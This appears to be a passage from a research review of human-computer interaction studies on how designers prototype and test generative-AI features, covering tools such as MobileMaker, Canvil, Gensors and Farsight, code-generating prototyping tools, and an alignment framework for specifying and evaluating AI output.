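The researchers then had the two designers who had come up with the apps each spend about 30 minutes reviewing and running the testers' revisions. The designers at first hesitated to let testers "short-circuit" the design process, but came to see a working revision as stronger feedback than a comment. One called it "very powerful and a more convincing form of feedback", because a vague request for a feature is easy to dismiss.

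The saved inputs helped the two designers understand requests that made little sense alone. One tester asked to turn Img2Playlist into "video2playlist". This puzzled the designers until they saw that the tester had taken a series of photos around a game room. They guessed that the tester wanted video because it would capture the atmosphere better than a still picture. They also wanted to know the tester's reasons, and to have a way to group and count similar revisions, since a whole team has to be convinced before a product changes.

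These reactions come from two people who had advised on MobileMaker from the beginning, so they were likely to see its merits. *LikeThis! Empowering App Users to Submit UI Improvement Suggestions Instead of Complaints* (Wei, Ebrahimi Pourasad and Maalej, 2026) tested a similar idea on finished apps. In its tool, a user describes a problem and attaches a screenshot, and AI models generate three pictures of how the screen could look. The user sends the best one to the developers along with the complaint. Fifteen people used the tool on ten apps and sent 68 reports, which five developers of those apps assessed.

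The developers said they could directly implement a change in 58.8% of cases when they judged the complaint alone, and in 70.6% when they judged the suggested improvement. The share of cases where they did not know what to do fell from 19.1% to 4.4%. But they always saw the complaint first, so some of the gain may have come from looking at the same problem twice. The researchers had also recruited the developers through personal contacts.

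A change that is easy to implement can also be the wrong one. All five developers pointed out that some suggestions broke the phone platform's rules or ignored important edge cases. One objected that the pictures showed a single screen and left out the rest of what the user was trying to do: "In some cases, the real fix belongs two steps earlier." MobileMaker's one-screen apps carry the same risk, and seeing more of each tester's "user journey", as the two designers wanted, would somewhat reduce it.

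## Have later studies and tools confirmed or overtaken these findings?

*CANVIL* (Feng, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest check by another group on the PromptInfuser and MobileMaker studies. The researchers, most of them at the University of Washington or Microsoft Research, built their own Figma tool rather than retesting PromptInfuser, but they watched designers do much the same kind of work.

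### Writing a model's standing instructions

In mid-2023 Feng and colleagues interviewed 12 designers at a large technology company who worked on products that used language models. Most could not try the model themselves. One had to ask engineers what a summary would look like at 50, 100 and 150 characters and wait for the results. Another said a round like this could take a couple of weeks. So even with prompting, designers still depended on engineers in everyday product work.

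Canvil lets a designer write a *system prompt*, standing instructions that apply to everything a user enters. It appears in Figma as a card with five fields, for the model's role and tone, its audience, the steps it should follow, "guardrails" for sensitive or off-topic requests, and examples. The designer can test the instructions on the card, or have Canvil take text from a mockup and put the model's answer back into the mockup. Feng and colleagues borrowed this second mode from Petridis and colleagues.

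The Canvil paper criticises PromptInfuser for supporting prototyping but "not necessarily deeper adaptation of model behavior". This is only partly fair. A PromptInfuser prompt could hold the same instructions, and the designer who added facts from Wikipedia to an example was already adapting the model in this sense. Canvil doesn't retrain the model either. It adds a form whose questions remind designers to decide who the audience is or how the model should handle an inappropriate request, which a blank prompt box doesn't do.

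For the main study, 17 designers in six groups worked on an app that suggests three-course menus from a list of ingredients. They each spent 40 minutes designing alone for at least two of three user groups (in the United States, Turkey and India), and then compared their work.

As with PromptInfuser, designers changed the interface in response to the model's behavior. One could not get the right level of detail in recipes by rewriting the instructions, so they added a box where users could specify it. Another compared a chat with a form to see which worked better given the model's sensitivity to wording. Others left the screen unchanged and rewrote the instructions until the answers fitted. The variation between runs bothered people here too, and one designer worried about how a very long answer would affect the layout.

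Some also wanted to work on the prompt separately from the mockup. One preferred to try the model on the card first, and another found it "a little scary" to have answers go straight into the mockup. PromptInfuser's users had also asked for this separation, which makes it more likely that designers in general prefer to get a prompt roughly right before connecting it to a mockup.

The study provides less evidence about whether designers can foresee users' needs. One designer wrote a guardrail for Turkish users that ruled out pork and alcohol and asked for suitable meals before dawn and after dusk during Ramadan. But the researchers had handed out descriptions of each group that covered dietary restrictions. Turning a known need into an instruction is useful, but the designer did not have to discover the need. The study also had no comparison workflow, so it can't show how much the live model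 in Figma helped. Feng and colleagues warn that a few rounds of tinkering do not give designers a comprehensive understanding of a model, and that a finished product needs formal tests on a wide range of inputs.

### Starting from a good example

In *Content-Centric Prototyping of Generative AI Applications*, Subramonyam, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) watched 39 professionals in the United States and India, none of whom had built a generative AI app before. The participants worked in 13 teams, each with a designer, an engineer and a product manager. Each team spent 60 to 70 minutes using MakerSuite to prototype a tool to help an agency write Instagram advertisements for its clients.

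Most teams took an existing advertisement and worked backwards to a prompt that would produce something similar. This helped them get started, which one designer had found hard ("I don't even know where to begin"), but it also tied them to the example. In the first five sessions, the researchers supplied a detailed example about a beauty product, and teams tended to build a tool for that product alone. The researchers then switched to posts from a beauty brand and a clothing brand, and later teams made more general tools. This wasn't a planned experiment, and other things may have differed between the sessions, but using two unlike examples takes almost no effort. The designers in PromptInfuser's baseline had a similar problem because they laid out their screens around ideal content.

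Teams found it hard to judge whether a prompt worked. They usually changed one detail and looked for a matching change in the output. One team swapped the National Football League for tennis in an energy drink advertisement to see whether the wording was general enough. Another changed the age of the audience and decided that the model "doesn't understand the concept of age". That team's engineer suspected that the examples in the prompt were confusing the model. Even when a prompt worked, people often couldn't say why, and one designer was uneasy about releasing something that felt like a black box.

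Participants' own judgements could also be unreliable. One product manager asked for at least 100 characters, got 174, and complained that the model had ignored the requirement. Unless the manager misspoke, the model had done what it was told. In another session, the model wrote an advertisement for a competition and made up a closing date and prizes, including NBA team joggers. "I wonder, is that even a thing?" the manager said, but was happy for the model to invent prizes. If the advertisement had been published, the client might have had to supply them. As in the PromptInfuser study, a participant noticed how an answer read but did not treat its content as a failure.

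### Asking a model what could go wrong

In all these studies, people mostly found failures by chance, when they entered something that caused one. To help find them, one designer in the Canvil study used one card to write test inputs for another. Two research tools offer such help to all their users, and Terry co-authored the papers on both.

Liu, Fiannaca and colleagues (2025), in *Gensors*, describe a way to turn a camera into a sensor by typing a request such as "tell me if my toddler might damage something". Petridis and Cai worked on it as well. In an early trial with six designers, people had tested their sensors only on what was around them. One kept moving things on and off his couch and coffee table, and described the result as "tunnel vision". The finished tool works like this:

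1. A model suggests up to four criteria at a time, such as whether there are fragile objects in view. The user can edit these or write others.
2. A separate short prompt checks the camera's pictures against each criterion and explains the result, so the user can see which check went wrong.
3. For each criterion, a model works out what might make it hard to judge and suggests two tests to try in the room.
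4. Another prompt combines the results into a verdict.

The researchers had first tried suggesting tests for the sensor as a whole, but these were too general, such as changing the lighting.

They then asked 12 people from their own company to build two sensors at home, one for a cluttered desk and one for dangers to a toddler. Each person spent 25 minutes with Gensors and 25 with an ordinary prompt editor. On seven-point scales, participants rated Gensors significantly higher for control (6.26 on average, against 4.5), for understanding what the model could detect (6.08 against 4.17) and for working out and communicating their requirements (6.42 against 4.17). They also rated their ability to test the sensor higher with Gensors (6.25 against 4.95), but this difference, on the question closest to foreseeing failures, was not significant.

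The individual cases are more encouraging. One suggested test was to stack objects of similar colours on the desk, and the sensor did have trouble telling them apart. Another was to hide part of a coin, a choking hazard, behind something larger. Many participants had not thought of uncovered power outlets until Gensors listed them. People using the prompt editor also set up tests, such as adding a soda can to a tidy desk, but tended to miss the trickier situations.

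Some suggestions were bad. A feature that compares example pictures mistakenly detected a toilet in one participant's bedroom and proposed checking whether its lid was closed. Another participant found the suggested criteria "too easy to say yes to", and worried that people would stop thinking about what they wanted themselves. Gensors used Google's Gemini 1.5 models both to suggest criteria and to check them, so the suggestions may miss whatever these models tend to miss. Even so, a suggested test takes little effort to try, and the result doesn't depend on the suggestion being clever. *Botender* (2025) similarly uses generated cases to help communities designing AI agents find common flaws in their prompts.

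*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) is a tool for identifying harm an app could do, including when the model works properly. It runs beside a prompt editor and shows news articles about AI incidents related to the prompt. It also uses a language model to list possible uses of the app, the people each use would affect, and how they might be harmed. In the full version, but not the "Lite" one, users can explore and edit these lists in a branching diagram.

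Prompt writers clearly needed a reminder of this kind. Before building Farsight, the researchers interviewed ten people who wrote prompts at Google. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing them.

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 Google employees. Everyone first had up to ten minutes to list possible harms from an email summariser without help. They then considered a classifier for toxic text in three groups of 14, using Farsight, Farsight Lite or a document of existing guidance. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. Compared with their first list, Farsight users named 2.42 more harms on average, Lite users named 3.00 more, and the guidance group named 0.14 fewer. Farsight's users had therefore learned something they could apply without the tool, at least a few minutes later. Many had at first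 thought about the model's faults, but now started by considering who would use the app and for what.

The longer list of harms may not be a better one. Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, scored the harms for likelihood and severity, and neither average changed significantly. However, the raters hardly agreed with each other. Their *weighted kappa*, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, three raters scored the likelihood of the same harm, a wrong summary that damages a journalist's reputation, as 1, 4 and 3 out of 4. With ratings this noisy, the study could easily have missed a real change in quality in either direction.

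Participants also complained that Farsight gave no advice on preventing the harms, and one said that knowing about misuses they could not stop made them anxious. Still, Farsight can bring up problems that an infused mockup would not, such as students using a working summariser to cheat on homework. But it doesn't run the designer's prompt on awkward inputs, so it would not have shown anyone a third dish in a space meant for two.

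### Tools that write the whole app

Designers no longer need a research plugin to get a working prototype. Adobe's *From idea to interface*, a guide by one of the company's design engineering managers, lists Cursor, v0, Replit, Bolt and Figma Make as tools that turn a typed description into code. Adobe's designers use such tools to build prototypes that run AI models. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) also names Lovable, Google Stitch, Framer and Claude Design, and cites a 2026 survey in which 68% of professional product designers used Figma's AI features, including Figma Make.

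The tools differ in how much they build. According to *Usable but Conventional* (2026), Stitch generates an interface and exports its front-end code, the part that runs on the user's screen, while Lovable can create a complete website. An app with an AI feature also needs a connection to a model, so a good-looking result may still be a mockup.

Because these tools write ordinary code, they lack most of the technical limits of the two Google tools. PromptInfuser could connect only text fields, but Adobe reports that some tools can now make working sliders and image drop areas from a design file. MobileMaker offered a fixed set of widgets on a single screen, a restriction that generated code doesn't have. Participants in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* described testing prototypes across whole flows and scenarios.

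Li, Maheshwari and Voelker (2025) give a more mixed account in *User-Centered Design with AI in the Loop*. They used v0 and Bolt to prototype an interface for traffic engineers who needed to search years of Indiana road data. Sketches drew few detailed criticisms because the engineers saw them as preliminary. Working prototypes, which the engineers could open from a link, drew fuller feedback and ideas for new features. This agrees with the MobileMaker study, where testers learned a lot by using an app and changing it.

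But errors built up when the team asked for repeated revisions, and starting a new conversation made it hard to fit the pieces together. When they uploaded pictures of their Figma designs, the tools copied the appearance accurately but got the interactions wrong. This is one small team's experience on free plans in 2025, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. The product was also a data interface with no AI feature, so the case provides no direct evidence about foreseeing a model's failures.

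Li and colleagues asked the tools to fill the prototype with dummy data, which was sensible for trying out a search form. If a designer did the same for an AI recipe app, the tool would write plausible recipes into the code, and the prototype would seem to work without ever calling a model. Its content would be invented, as in the old mockups, but more convincing. Designers can avoid this by checking that a new input gets a new answer from the model the product would use.

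Generating code doesn't change the findings about model output and users' needs. Answers still vary in length, for instance, and someone still has to decide what a playlist should match. Even the tendency to make small changes seems to have persisted. Participants in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* preferred small adjustments to sweeping ones, though their reason was to avoid breaking what already worked.

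Whether designers foresee failures better or worse with these tools is an open question. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* reports a randomised experiment with Figma Make, but it measures time. Faster building could leave designers more time to try odd inputs, but a polished app may look finished before anyone has tried them. When an app fails, the fault may now also be in generated code that the designer can't read.

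### Terry on specifying and evaluating

Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, observe that people now describe the outcome they want and leave the AI to work out how to produce it. They divide alignment into three parts. *Specification alignment* is agreement on the outcome. "Write a TODO app", for example, leaves out the programming language, the platform and the features, so the AI might state its interpretation and let the user correct it, before or even after it writes the code. The AI may also need to tell the user what it can't do. *Process alignment* concerns how the AI does the work and how far the user can control it. *Evaluation alignment* means helping the user to check that the result meets their goal and, more ambitiously, to understand it, for instance by running the code in a safe environment or adding comments. The paper is about people using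 AI systems, with image generators and coding assistants as its worked examples. It cites PromptMaker as evidence that people struggle to get what they want through natural language, but it doesn't mention PromptInfuser or MobileMaker. Subramonyam and colleagues connect these ideas to prototyping, arguing that their teams used example advertisements to work out what the model should produce and to influence how it did so. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) applies the same terms to finished systems, arguing that a model fails at evaluation alignment if users can't verify its answers, even when those answers are correct.
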